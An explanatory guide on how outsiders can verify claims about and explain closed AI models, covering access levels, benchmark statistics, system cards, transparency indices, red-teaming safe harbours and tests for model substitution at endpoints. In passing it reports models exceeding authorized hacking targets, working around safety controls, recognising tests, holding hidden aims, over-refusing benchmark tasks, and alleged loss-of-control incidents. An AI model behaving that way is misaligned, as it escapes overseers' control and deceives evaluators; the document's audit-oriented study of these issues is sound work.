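# Checking and explaining closed AI models from outside

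## What "verifiable" and "explainable" mean when a model's internals are hidden

Many of the most widely used artificial intelligence (AI) models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the model's weights private and everyone else uses it through a product or a programming interface. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. Academics, journalists, regulators and customers still want to check developers' claims about these models and understand why the models behave as they do. Here, an outside researcher is someone who has no special arrangement with the developer and can only send inputs, read outputs and read what the developer publishes.

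In 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4, then its newest model, had passed a simulated bar exam, the test American lawyers take before they can practise. A legal researcher with an ordinary account might want to know whether she can rely on the model for case law. She cannot inspect its weights or training data, but she can ask it questions whose answers are in court records and count the errors. Dahl and colleagues did this in 2024. *The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT-4 invented material in 58% of their queries about federal court cases, and Llama 2, a model from Meta, did so in 88%. Both models are several generations old, so these figures do not carry over to current ones.

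A model may pass an exam and still invent court rulings, so the 58% figure does not refute OpenAI's claim. But it undercuts the larger claim that many people took from the announcement, that the model knew the law. The figure also does not explain why the model invents rulings.

### Secrecy and complexity

Meta published the weights of Llama 2, but nobody could tell from them which court cases the model would get wrong. "Hidden internals" therefore covers two obstacles, lack of access and difficulty of interpretation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if it is either proprietary or too complicated for any human to comprehend. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, makes nearly the same distinction, between internals an observer cannot access and internals she knows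 but cannot interpret.

Philosophers of computer simulation give a more exact version. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) starts from Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a process is "epistemically opaque" to a person who does not know every element of it that bears on whether its result is right. Durán and Formanek distinguish a person who lacks access to the steps from one who has access but cannot survey them, meaning that she could not check them all in the time a human has. Someone who knows the hardware can survey a program that prints "hello world", but nobody can survey the billions of multiplications behind one chatbot answer.

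A model can also be secret without being too complex to understand. American courts use COMPAS, a proprietary tool that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again after release. Rudin reports that a list of three rules, which uses only age and the number of past crimes, predicts re-arrest about as accurately. If the owner published the COMPAS formula, people might well be able to follow it. GPT-4 was both secret and complex. Publishing its weights would have let people study it with more tools, but like Llama 2, it would still have been too complex to understand.

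### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access, which determine how much of a model is hidden from a researcher. The examples in the table apply these kinds to the legal questions.

| Access | What it gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and observe outputs, and nothing more | Ask 1,000 questions about court cases and count the invented rulings |
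| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) | See whether those probabilities are lower when the model invents a case name |
| White-box | The weights and the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes for an input), with the ability to run, inspect and alter the model | Test whether the activations differ between real and invented cases |
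| Outside-the-box | Information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the model | Search the training data for the exam questions |

One kind of access does not necessarily include another. A researcher who holds all of Llama 2's weights still cannot search Meta's training data, because weights are not a record of the data used to train them. Casper and colleagues criticize black-box access because the researcher tests the whole system at once and cannot separate the model from any filters the developer has placed before or after it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents testing the whole system as an advantage, because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice, and treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Whether that minimum is also enough is disputed.

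### When a claim is verifiable

A claim is verifiable for an outsider if she can run a procedure whose result would probably differ if the claim were false, and can state how often the procedure errs. She needs two numbers to state this. The detection rate is the share of false claims the procedure catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true claims it wrongly rejects. Three claims a developer might make differ greatly in how verifiable they are by this definition.

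A researcher can check the claim that a model scores 80% on a test by drawing 500 questions at random from a large pool and deciding in advance to reject the claim if the score falls below 75%. If the true rate is 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points, and bad luck pushes the score below 75% in about 3 runs out of 1,000. If the true rate is 70%, the score falls below 75% about 99 times in 100. So the claim is verifiable, at least against an exaggeration of ten points, but the procedure is nearly useless against a small exaggeration. If the true rate is 78%, it rejects the claim only about one time in twenty.

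A developer may claim that its model was not trained on a particular test. The researcher can give the model the first half of each test question and see whether it completes the second half word for word. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this probe exposes 30% of the models whose developers did train on the test and wrongly implicates 1% of the others. If she starts at even odds that the developer trained on the test, a word-for-word completion raises that probability to 97%, while no completion lowers it only to 41%. She may catch a false denial but cannot confirm a true one, because most false denials would also produce no completion. The claim is therefore not verifiable under the definition. Researchers call training on the test contamination, and Casper and colleagues list it among the problems that access to the training data helps with.

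The claim "It has no hidden aim" is not verifiable under the definition. A hidden aim would be a goal that shapes the model's behaviour only in circumstances the testers do not reproduce, so the test results would look the same whether the claim was true or false. Casper and colleagues make the general point that no finite number of queries yields a guarantee about a black box without further assumptions. Biecek and colleagues add that a model may pass because it has learned to recognise tests.

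More access can change what an outsider can conclude about a claim. Casper and colleagues give the example of checking whether a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. An outsider can compare its answers to users who call themselves conservative or liberal, but however many even-handed pairs she collects, the next one may differ. With white-box access, she could train a classifier on the model's activations to predict the user's politics. If no classifier can do this, the model probably holds no usable trace of the difference, which is much stronger evidence than even-handed answers that it does not tailor its responses.

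### Verifying a claim and explaining a behaviour

A model's test scores can be verified without being explained. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups trained models to detect the disease in chest X-rays, and the models scored very well on the standard tests. Anyone who re-ran the tests would have confirmed the scores, but would not have learned the reason for them. In a 2021 study cited by Biecek and colleagues, DeGrave and colleagues found that the models were often picking up features of particular hospitals, such as the medical devices visible in the images. This gave reason to expect the models to fail at other hospitals.

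An explanation can also succeed when the claim fails. Caruana and colleagues studied a model of pneumonia risk that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, describes how doctors came to distrust it. They had assumed that it compared patients who received the same care, but the care differed with the patient's history. This difference explains the low rating and shows why a hospital should not use it to decide whom to send home.

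In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) classify systems on two separate axes, validity and explainability. They call a reliable deep network that nobody can interpret "valid-opaque", and an interpretable system that hasn't yet been tested enough "pre-valid explainable".

### Explaining one answer and explaining a pattern

Requests for an explanation are ambiguous too. A local explanation gives the reasons for a single output, such as why the model invented a particular ruling in one answer. A global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour at the macro level, meaning across many inputs, where patterns appear that no single output shows. For example, Biecek and colleagues report that Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, makes up whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of transcriptions. Someone checking ten transcripts would probably find none of these errors,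 but ten thousand would contain around a hundred to compare.

People generalize from local explanations, which cover a single prediction, to the whole model without noticing. Zewe (2022), in *Unpacking black-box models*, gives the example of a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. A local method highlights "flawless" and "charming" as the words that drove one positive verdict, and the reader concludes that positive words always push the verdict up, which may not be true. Yilun Zhou and two colleagues built ExSum, a tool that tests such conclusions on an entire dataset after the user writes them as rules. It reports how much of the data a rule covers, how often the rule holds where it applies, and how precise it is, since a rule can be so vague that it always holds but isn't useful.

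ExSum starts from local explanations. An outsider may have only the model's outputs, but can still apply the same rigor. Mittelstadt mentions a definition of interpretability that suits this situation, under which a model is interpretable if a well-informed person can consistently predict what it will do. The standard for an explanation made from outside is therefore how well it predicts outputs on inputs that weren't used to form it.

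Suppose the researcher in the legal example suspects that the model makes up rulings for obscure courts but gets famous ones right. She writes 200 new questions, half about district courts and half about the Supreme Court, and predicts an invented ruling for every district-court question and none for the rest. The model invents 75 rulings in the first half and 30 in the second, so her predictions are right 75 + 70 = 145 times, or 72.5%. Predicting an invented ruling every time would have been right 105 times, or 52.5%. Her explanation is therefore 20 percentage points more accurate than that simple guess, but it fails to predict the model's behaviour on more than a quarter of the questions.

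An explanation that predicts a model's outputs well may still not be faithful. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, not how convincing it sounds. Rudin's example is an analysis of COMPAS by ProPublica, an American news organisation. ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused the tool of depending on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a formula containing race could also predict the scores of a tool that used only age and criminal history. The fit therefore could not show whether COMPAS uses race.

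So the "new inputs" must include inputs on which the rival explanations disagree, such as pairs of defendants with the same age and record but different race. A researcher who chooses her own inputs can build such pairs, but one who only receives a file of past decisions depends on the file containing them. Even with such pairs, different computations can yield the same outputs, so testing from outside can never guarantee that an explanation is faithful to the model's computation. Rudin prefers "summaries of predictions" or "trends" to "explanation" for a surrogate model, which is a simpler model that imitates a black box. Those terms fairly describe most of what an outsider can produce at the macro level, though a well-tested trend is still useful.

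### Is reliability enough?

Explanations from outside are limited, but perhaps nobody needs them. Durán and Formanek defend a version of this view, called computational reliabilism. They argue that people can be justified in believing a computer simulation's results without being able to survey its steps, provided the simulation is reliable. Their view builds on the work of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman used the example of a reliable espresso machine. If you can keep using the machine, one good cup makes another more likely, whether or not you know how the machine works.

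Everything then depends on how one establishes reliability, for which Durán and Formanek name four sources: tests of the software against the mathematics and of its results against the world; agreement between differently built models; the record of earlier successes and failures with the same techniques; and the judgement of experts. For agreement between models, they cite two simulations of an epidemic in Italy that had quite different structures. Their predictions of when the epidemic would peak were close, although one gave a share of people affected that was 5% to 10% higher. Anyone who relies on one of these sources must also give reasons for trusting it, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where that chain of reasons ends.

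When Durán extends the theory to machine learning, he concedes that accuracy alone does not make an algorithm reliable. His example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks one group above another. (Durán reads this as about 95% of faces classified correctly, which is a different quantity.) When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had found some pattern in the photographs. Durán denies that this justified calling anybody a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network was not connected to any knowledge about them. He therefore asks that an algorithm perform well technically, be grounded in the relevant science, and be scrutinized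 by a community that can reject its results.

He also concedes that a model can be reliable in one place but not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology had a good reputation in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

The theory is hard to apply to a closed model. Durán calls it external because it does not require seeing the algorithm's inner workings, but much of the evidence he wants, such as how a team curated its data or which experts took part, is in the developer's files. An outsider has only the tests she can run herself and the public debate. Goldman's condition that the machine stays at your disposal is also hard to meet, since a developer can replace the model behind an interface, and the old model's record of good results is then little reason to trust the new one.

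Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel reach a similar position from a legal perspective. They argue that regulators should prioritise validation, meaning tests that outputs are reliable, consistent and robust, because explanations of complex models are costly and often misleading. A bad explanation can lead people to accept wrong advice without checking it. Their case rests on arguments about regulation and cost, not on a trial comparing validation with explanation. They concede that validation must not become an excuse for opacity, and that developers should provide explanations where the cost is reasonable.

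Biecek and colleagues object that testing covers only the conditions testers think of, while the worst failures tend to occur under other conditions. The objection is sound, but it matters more for some uses than others. Past inputs are a fair guide to future ones for a model that transcribes interviews, but not for a model that strangers will try to misuse.

Because explanations are weak, Rudin argues instead that high-stakes decisions should use models people can read in the first place. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be identical to it, she says, so every separate explanation is wrong somewhere. If it is wrong a tenth of the time, nobody knows which tenth. She also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and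 correcting the data brought much larger gains. Complexity also makes input errors more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person, and if clerks mistype 1% of them independently, about 73% of the forms contain an error.

Her evidence is strong for tables of meaningful features such as age or prior arrests, but it doesn't cover open-ended conversation, where nobody has a three-rule substitute for a large language model. She accepts that some high-stakes field might require a black box, though she had not found one, and that unreadable models help show what accuracy is possible. An outsider studying a chatbot can conclude from her argument that a court should not use it to set bail, however well it performs in tests.

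The remaining position treats the behaviour of machines as a subject for study in its own right. Iyad Rahwan and 22 colleagues proposed it in *Machine behaviour* (*Nature*, 2019), using the study of animals as their model. Biologists learned a great deal about animals by watching and experimenting before they could trace much of what happens inside them. In Quanta Magazine's *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Rahwan says that talking about a machine's behaviour does not imply it has agency, since scientists also study the behaviour of ants and single-celled organisms. The approach suits outsiders well, and they have an advantage over zoologists because they can put the same question to a model a thousand times with one word changed.

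Studying a model only from outside risks repeating the mistake of behaviourism, the school of psychology that treated the mind as a black box and studied only stimulus and response. Biecek and colleagues note that it lost its dominance in the 1950s, when psychologists began to study the mind as a system that processes information. Rahwan's programme avoids that mistake, at least as described. Nautilus' *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline* describes a field that can proceed "without necessarily appealing to the machine's internal mechanisms", which leaves room for studying them. *Machine behaviour* adds that researchers who study animals combine physiology and biochemistry with ecology and evolution. The programme also adopts the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen's four questions about any behaviour: what it is for, what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual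 and how it evolved. An outsider can use experiments to study what a closed model's behaviour is for, but would need white-box access to study its mechanism and the training records to study its development.

Much of the remaining disagreement between these positions is about how closely future cases will resemble those already tested. Under reliabilism, test results support conclusions about future cases only when the situations are similar. With a readable model, a user can work out what it will do in an untested situation. She can't do this with a closed language model, so she has to argue each time that the situations are similar, based on what she knows about who will use the model and for what.

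## Sort a developer's claims by what an outsider can test

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document that reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A card can run to hundreds of pages. An outside researcher can check some of its claims within a day but can never check others, so sorting the claims before testing any of them avoids wasted work.

### From a sentence to a test

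Some claims are too vague to test. OpenAI launched its flagship model in September 2026 with a page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that calls it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". No result could refute this, because OpenAI does not define intelligence or alignment in a way that anyone could measure. The page also claims that, on hacking tasks designed to tempt a model out of bounds, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. A result could refute this narrower claim, so it is a candidate for testing.

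To make a claim testable, the researcher writes down which version of the model it covers, what behaviour it describes, under what conditions, how to measure that behaviour, and what result would refute the claim. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks that the model works on at a computer's command line, including physics simulations and formal proofs.

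Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 to anyone and offers Mythos 5.1 only to vetted users. The two models have the same weights, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on the same benchmark. A researcher with an ordinary account can test only Fable 5.1's score of 55.8%.

The behaviour is completing a task, and the measure is the share of attempts that succeed. The conditions take the most work to pin down:

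| Condition | What Anthropic discloses | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort (how much the model may think before answering) | Maximum | Nothing |
| Harness (the software around the model, which supplies its prompts and tools) | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in its "bare" mode | The version of the tool |
| Number of attempts | 15 per task, averaged | Nothing |
| Task subset | 990 attempts in all, which at 15 each makes all 66 tasks | Nothing |
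| Grader | Nothing | What decides whether an attempt succeeded |
| Spending | Nothing | The cost per task |

Anthropic warns that the choice of sandbox provider, the company whose machines host the tasks, might still affect a few results, but does not name the one it used. It also does not report how often Fable's safeguards interrupted attempts on this benchmark. According to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), the previous model, Fable 5, refused on safety grounds in 20.9% of attempts on an earlier version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over. Part of Fable 5's published score therefore came from Opus 4.8. If this also happened with Fable 5.1, it could explain much of the five-point gap to Mythos 5.1.

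The researcher can now choose the result that would refute the claim. Suppose she can afford five attempts per task, or 330 in all. If she treats the attempts as independent, her score has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points and Anthropic's about 1.6, so the difference has a standard error of √(2.7² + 1.6²), or about 3.1. She decides in advance to reject the claim if she measures less than 49.5%, about two standard errors below 55.8%. She would then reject a true claim by chance about 2% of the time. If Fable 5.1 really solved 45% under these conditions, she would reject the claim about 95% of the time, but if it solved 50%, she would do so less than half the time.

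Each test condition that Anthropic doesn't disclose weakens a refutation, since Anthropic could blame a low score on her sandbox or her version of Claude Code. That defence would be fairly weak on this benchmark, because the undisclosed details probably don't matter much. The public leaderboard also uses Claude Code, and its separate runs produced scores close to Anthropic's. It reports 51.8% for Claude Opus 5, where Anthropic measured 52.3%, and 44.5% for Fable 5, where Anthropic measured 42.0%.

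OpenAI reports 57.9% for Astra on the same benchmark but gives less detail. It says in a general note that each score is the highest at any effort level, and that it ran its own models in its research environment or through its API. Taking the highest score can inflate the result. If a model truly solves 55% of tasks at each of five effort levels, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the five scores will average about 57.3%, which is 2.3 points too high. Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points in OpenAI's table. True scores usually differ between effort levels, which makes the inflation smaller, but the lead is still too small to rely on without knowing how many settings OpenAI tried.

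Developers also edit their cards after release, so the researcher should save a dated copy. Six days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected a test condition from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". Anyone who had already re-run that test with the limit had tested a claim Anthropic no longer made. OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) after six days, adding that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. That caution applies to the claim that Astra never went beyond its target.

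### Three groups of claims

Once the researcher has written a claim out in full, she can usually see what she would need to test it.

| Who can test it | Kinds of claim | Examples from Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with an account | Scores on public tasks; refusal rates | Fable 5.1 scores 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| An outsider with the developer's help | Scores on private tasks; results from unreleased or restricted models, or with safeguards removed | Astra scores 63.9% on OpenAI's internal database-migration tasks; without production safeguards, it turns 42.4% of the known software flaws in a benchmark called ExploitGym into working attacks |
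| Nobody, by means of queries | Training data; training compute (the computing power used); internal use; internal incidents | While Anthropic staff used Mythos 5.1, it worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs the company monitored |

A claim's topic does not determine whether an outsider can test it. Anthropic reports that its new model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. Refusal rates are normally easy to test from outside, but Anthropic measured this one on Mythos 5.1. A researcher who sends the same requests to Fable 5.1 is testing a model with more safeguards, so even a much higher refusal rate would not refute Anthropic's claim. She can still measure Fable's rate, which matters more to the public, but the result would be a new finding and not a test of that claim.

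A third party can also test a model in the developer's place. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, and keeps some of the tasks private. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the foundation, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. OpenAI's launch announcement features the higher score. An outsider cannot re-run either test, but can rely on a body that did not build the model and that published both scores.

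Outsiders can check some claims using evidence that exists outside the model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to approved security customers, found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser. Firefox's maintainers could confirm the flaws without using the model. OpenAI has also published a proof, produced with Astra's help, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, and any competent mathematician can check it. But checking the proof wouldn't show how much of the work Astra did, and neither would querying the model.

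Outsiders can sometimes test even claims about training data. Anthropic states that its web crawler identifies itself and obeys site owners' posted instructions for crawlers. A site owner can check this against her server logs, but only for her own site.

Many of the claims that matter most for safety are in the lower two rows of the table. A developer testing whether its model could help someone build a weapon has good reason to turn the safeguards off for the test and to keep that version from strangers.

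### How much developers disclose

When the outsider cannot test a claim, she depends on what developers choose to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they publish, using 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use after release. Two team members separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by nearly 10 points on average.

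The average final score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, earning 15% of the available points on average, followed by usage data at 25% and computing power at 26%. Outsiders have no way to test most of these subjects themselves.

Twelve of the 13 companies published results of capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM also published the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. Both release their models' weights, so no developer of a closed model in the index published these materials. None of the 13 disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders can only guess at contamination.

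The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators, changed 36 and kept only 9, often to set a stricter standard. They also scored four companies for the first time, which received 32, 26, 14 and 14, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49. The share of contacted companies that agreed to prepare a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. Some of the decline is real, though. For example, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The 2025 edition, the third, appears to be the latest.

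Developers earn points on the index for disclosing information, whether or not it is true. IBM earned a point for stating that one of its models cost about $10 million to build. The four amounts it listed add up to $10 million, but the team did not need to see IBM's accounts to award the point, so a company that invented its figures could have earned it too. A company can also earn some points by stating that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. A high score therefore means that a developer has made many specific claims. Those claims are useful to an outsider because later evidence may contradict them.

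Reporting standards apply a similar idea to individual tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist for how developers should report tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A grader gives each criterion 1 point if the report fully meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it does not. STREAM was not written for coding benchmarks, but its scale also works for the table of conditions for Terminal-Bench. Anthropic would earn full marks for effort, attempts and tasks, half for the harness and none for the grader or spending, for a total of 3.5 out of 6. Which points are missing matters more than the total, because an unreported grader could change the score, while an unreported cost makes a re-run harder to plan.

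*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied STREAM to three developers' reports from spring 2025. The reports predate the standard, so the results are a baseline and cannot show whether STREAM has changed what developers report.

### Terms of service, cost and withdrawn models

A claim that anyone can test in principle may still be risky to test. To measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests, a researcher has to send it some, which the developer's terms of service may forbid. The developer can then close her account. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. The speaker in the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* says researchers also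 worry about their chances of working at these companies later. These risks bias outside research toward harmless questions, which are much safer to ask.

The brief draws on a 2024 proposal by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, who examined seven leading developers and found that none fully protected independent research. They called for a safe harbour, a voluntary promise by companies not to punish research done in good faith. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes that companies protect such research even when it exposes them to criticism, and that in return researchers protect users' privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the business.

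In January 2026, the security company HackerOne announced a standard text for such promises, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026). It builds on a 2022 version for ordinary software, which Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* describes as widely adopted. The text protects a researcher only if the developer she is testing has adopted it, so she should check this before sending anything the developer's terms forbid.

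Other tests are too expensive for most outsiders. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) lists independent runs at $0.88 per test for Claude Opus 4.8 and $1.82 for GPT-5.5. At those prices, the 330 attempts in the example would cost between $290 and $600, but the actual cost would probably be higher because Fable 5.1 costs twice as much per token as Opus 4.8 and would run at maximum effort. ARC Prize spent $26,000 on its 62.7% result for Astra and $19,000 on the 99.9% result. Few outsiders could pay that much to check one number, though Wan and colleagues found that five companies, including Anthropic and Google, disclose how researchers can apply for free credits.

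Outsiders also have limited time to test some claims. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, ten weeks after Fable 5.1, and promises to keep it available for only a year, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. Anyone with an account can test this while both models are available. Once Anthropic retires Fable 5.1, nobody outside the company can measure how often it blocks legitimate requests, so researchers who may need that comparison later should collect its answers now.

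### What the law makes developers disclose

Some disclosure has become compulsory since 2024. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training content. Anthropic says in the Fable 5.1 card that it has to comply with both laws.

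These duties partly cover some subjects that outsiders cannot test with queries. A summary of training content is unlikely to show whether it included a particular benchmark, and California's incident reports go to a state office rather than to the public. There is some evidence that legal pressure increases disclosure. Wan and colleagues found high disclosure on subjects where the law or ordinary business practice expects it, such as acceptable-use policies, and low disclosure on how people use the models and what effects that use has.

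Lawsuits may reveal more because they can compel a company to hand over internal records, which no outside researcher can do. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over 80 incidents in which the company allegedly lost control of its AI systems, including a break-in that July at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Outsiders could not have arrived at that count by querying OpenAI's public models, but it remains an allegation until a court has examined it.

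## Confirm which model is answering

A researcher tests a named model by sending questions to an endpoint, the network address at which a provider serves that model. The provider may be the developer, a cloud company or a reseller, and she cannot see what runs behind the address. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider can cut the cost of serving a model by quantizing it (storing its weights at lower precision), swapping in a smaller model, or rerouting some requests when traffic is heavy. Providers may also update a model without telling anyone. In each case she is testing something other than the model she names, so she needs to check the endpoint first.

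*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes substitution, where a different model answers every request, from dilution, where it answers only a fraction. Dilution alone can make a test give the wrong result. Suppose a developer correctly claims that its model scores 80%, and a cheaper model scores 50%. If a reseller sends a fifth of the requests to the cheaper model, the expected score falls to 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74%. A researcher who asks 500 questions and rejects the developer's claim if the score is below 75% would wrongly reject it about two times in three.

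Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. The models that Cai and colleagues questioned gave a family name and a developer at best, and correctly answered fewer than 5% of direct questions about their size or precision. A hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often made them give the wrong name.

### Comparing two sets of answers

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat the problem as a two-sample test. The researcher sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a reference she trusts. She collects several answers from each because models choose their words partly at random. The null hypothesis is that both sources are equally likely to give any particular answer to a prompt.

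Their measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It is large when answers from different sources resemble each other less than answers from the same source do:

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two answers from the reference, q and q′ are two answers from the endpoint, E is the average over such pairs, and k measures how alike two answers are. Gao and colleagues set k to the number of positions where both answers have the same token.

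Suppose the prompt asks for a fruit, a colour and an animal, and each source answers four times.

| Reference | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| apple, red, dog | plum, blue, dog |
| apple, red, cat | plum, red, fox |
| apple, green, dog | plum, blue, fox |
| pear, red, dog | apple, blue, fox |

The six pairs of reference answers have 9 matching words in total, an average of 1.5 per pair, and so do the six pairs of endpoint answers. The 16 pairs that combine a reference answer with an endpoint answer also have 9 matches in total, an average of 0.5625. The MMD is therefore 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 × 0.5625 = 1.875.

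To find out whether chance could produce this value, the researcher pools the eight answers and splits them into two groups of four in every possible way. Of the 35 splits, only the original gives an MMD as high as 1.875, so the p-value is 1/35, or about 3%. If she rejects the null hypothesis whenever the p-value is below 5%, she will wrongly reject it at most 5% of the time.

Gao and colleagues simulated the test with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it had a median detection rate of 77.4% against models that were quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern in their word choice). The test is much weaker when an altered model supplies only some of the answers. When Cai and colleagues had a quantized version of a large Llama model supply 20% of them, the detection rate fell to about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate.

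*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gets more from each query, but the researcher needs the model's weights to run her own copy. For each of 100 ordinary prompts, she takes one answer from the endpoint and 100 from her copy. To score an answer, she finds each token's rank in her copy's list of likely next tokens and averages the logarithms of those ranks. For each prompt, she then calculates the share of her copy's answers that score lower than the endpoint's answer. If the models are the same, the endpoint's answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among her copy's answers, so the 100 shares spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard test of evenness, gives the p-value.

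Zhu and colleagues varied the fraction of requests answered by a substitute model from 0% to 100%, and averaged the detection rate over that range. The average was 39% to 64% for versions quantized to 4 bits per weight, but only 5% to 13% for 8-bit versions, which is little better than chance.

### Why honest endpoints fail a strict test

The null hypothesis of equal distributions is stricter than the researcher needs, because honest providers run the same weights in different ways. They use different hardware, and they process many users' requests together in batches, where the other requests slightly alter the computed probabilities. They also choose decoding settings, which control how those probabilities become text, such as the temperature (how random the choice of words is), repetition penalties and cut-offs that exclude unlikely tokens. Some add a default system prompt, a standing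 instruction given to the model before the user's text.

Cai and colleagues turned off the randomness and compared answers from several providers with those from their own copies of two models. Across 100 queries, the answers never exactly matched. Zhu and colleagues moved a model to a different type of graphics processor, and their rank test flagged it in 6% to 9% of trials instead of the intended 5%. The MMD test flagged one Hugging Face endpoint in every trial because the service dropped the space at the start of each answer. Once they restored the space, MMD flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials.

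A strict test correctly reports such differences, but they are not evidence of a cheaper model. Collecting more answers makes this problem worse, because a large enough sample will reveal even trivial differences. The alternative is to test a composite null hypothesis, which covers a range of legitimate configurations, and reject it only if none of them could explain the answers. Gao and colleagues allowed for the original weights at either full precision or the common 16-bit precision.

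Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, allow for many more. Their test relies on the fact that an unusual temperature or system prompt shifts all the answers a little, while dilution adds a few answers that are very odd for the claimed model. It also requires the weights, and it works as follows:

1. The researcher collects 200 answers, one per prompt, and uses her copy of the model to calculate how surprising each answer is. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Each answer's score is z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation. With invented numbers, an answer with a surprise of 66, where the model's own writing would average 45 with a standard deviation of 6, scores 3.5.
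2. She recalculates the scores at temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the temperature at which they add up to nearly zero. This removes most of any shift that affects the whole batch.
3. She counts the answers that still score above 3.
4. She compares the count with a threshold. To set it, she runs her own copy under 16 to 19 honest configurations, finds the count that 95% of simulated audits stay within for each one, and takes the largest.

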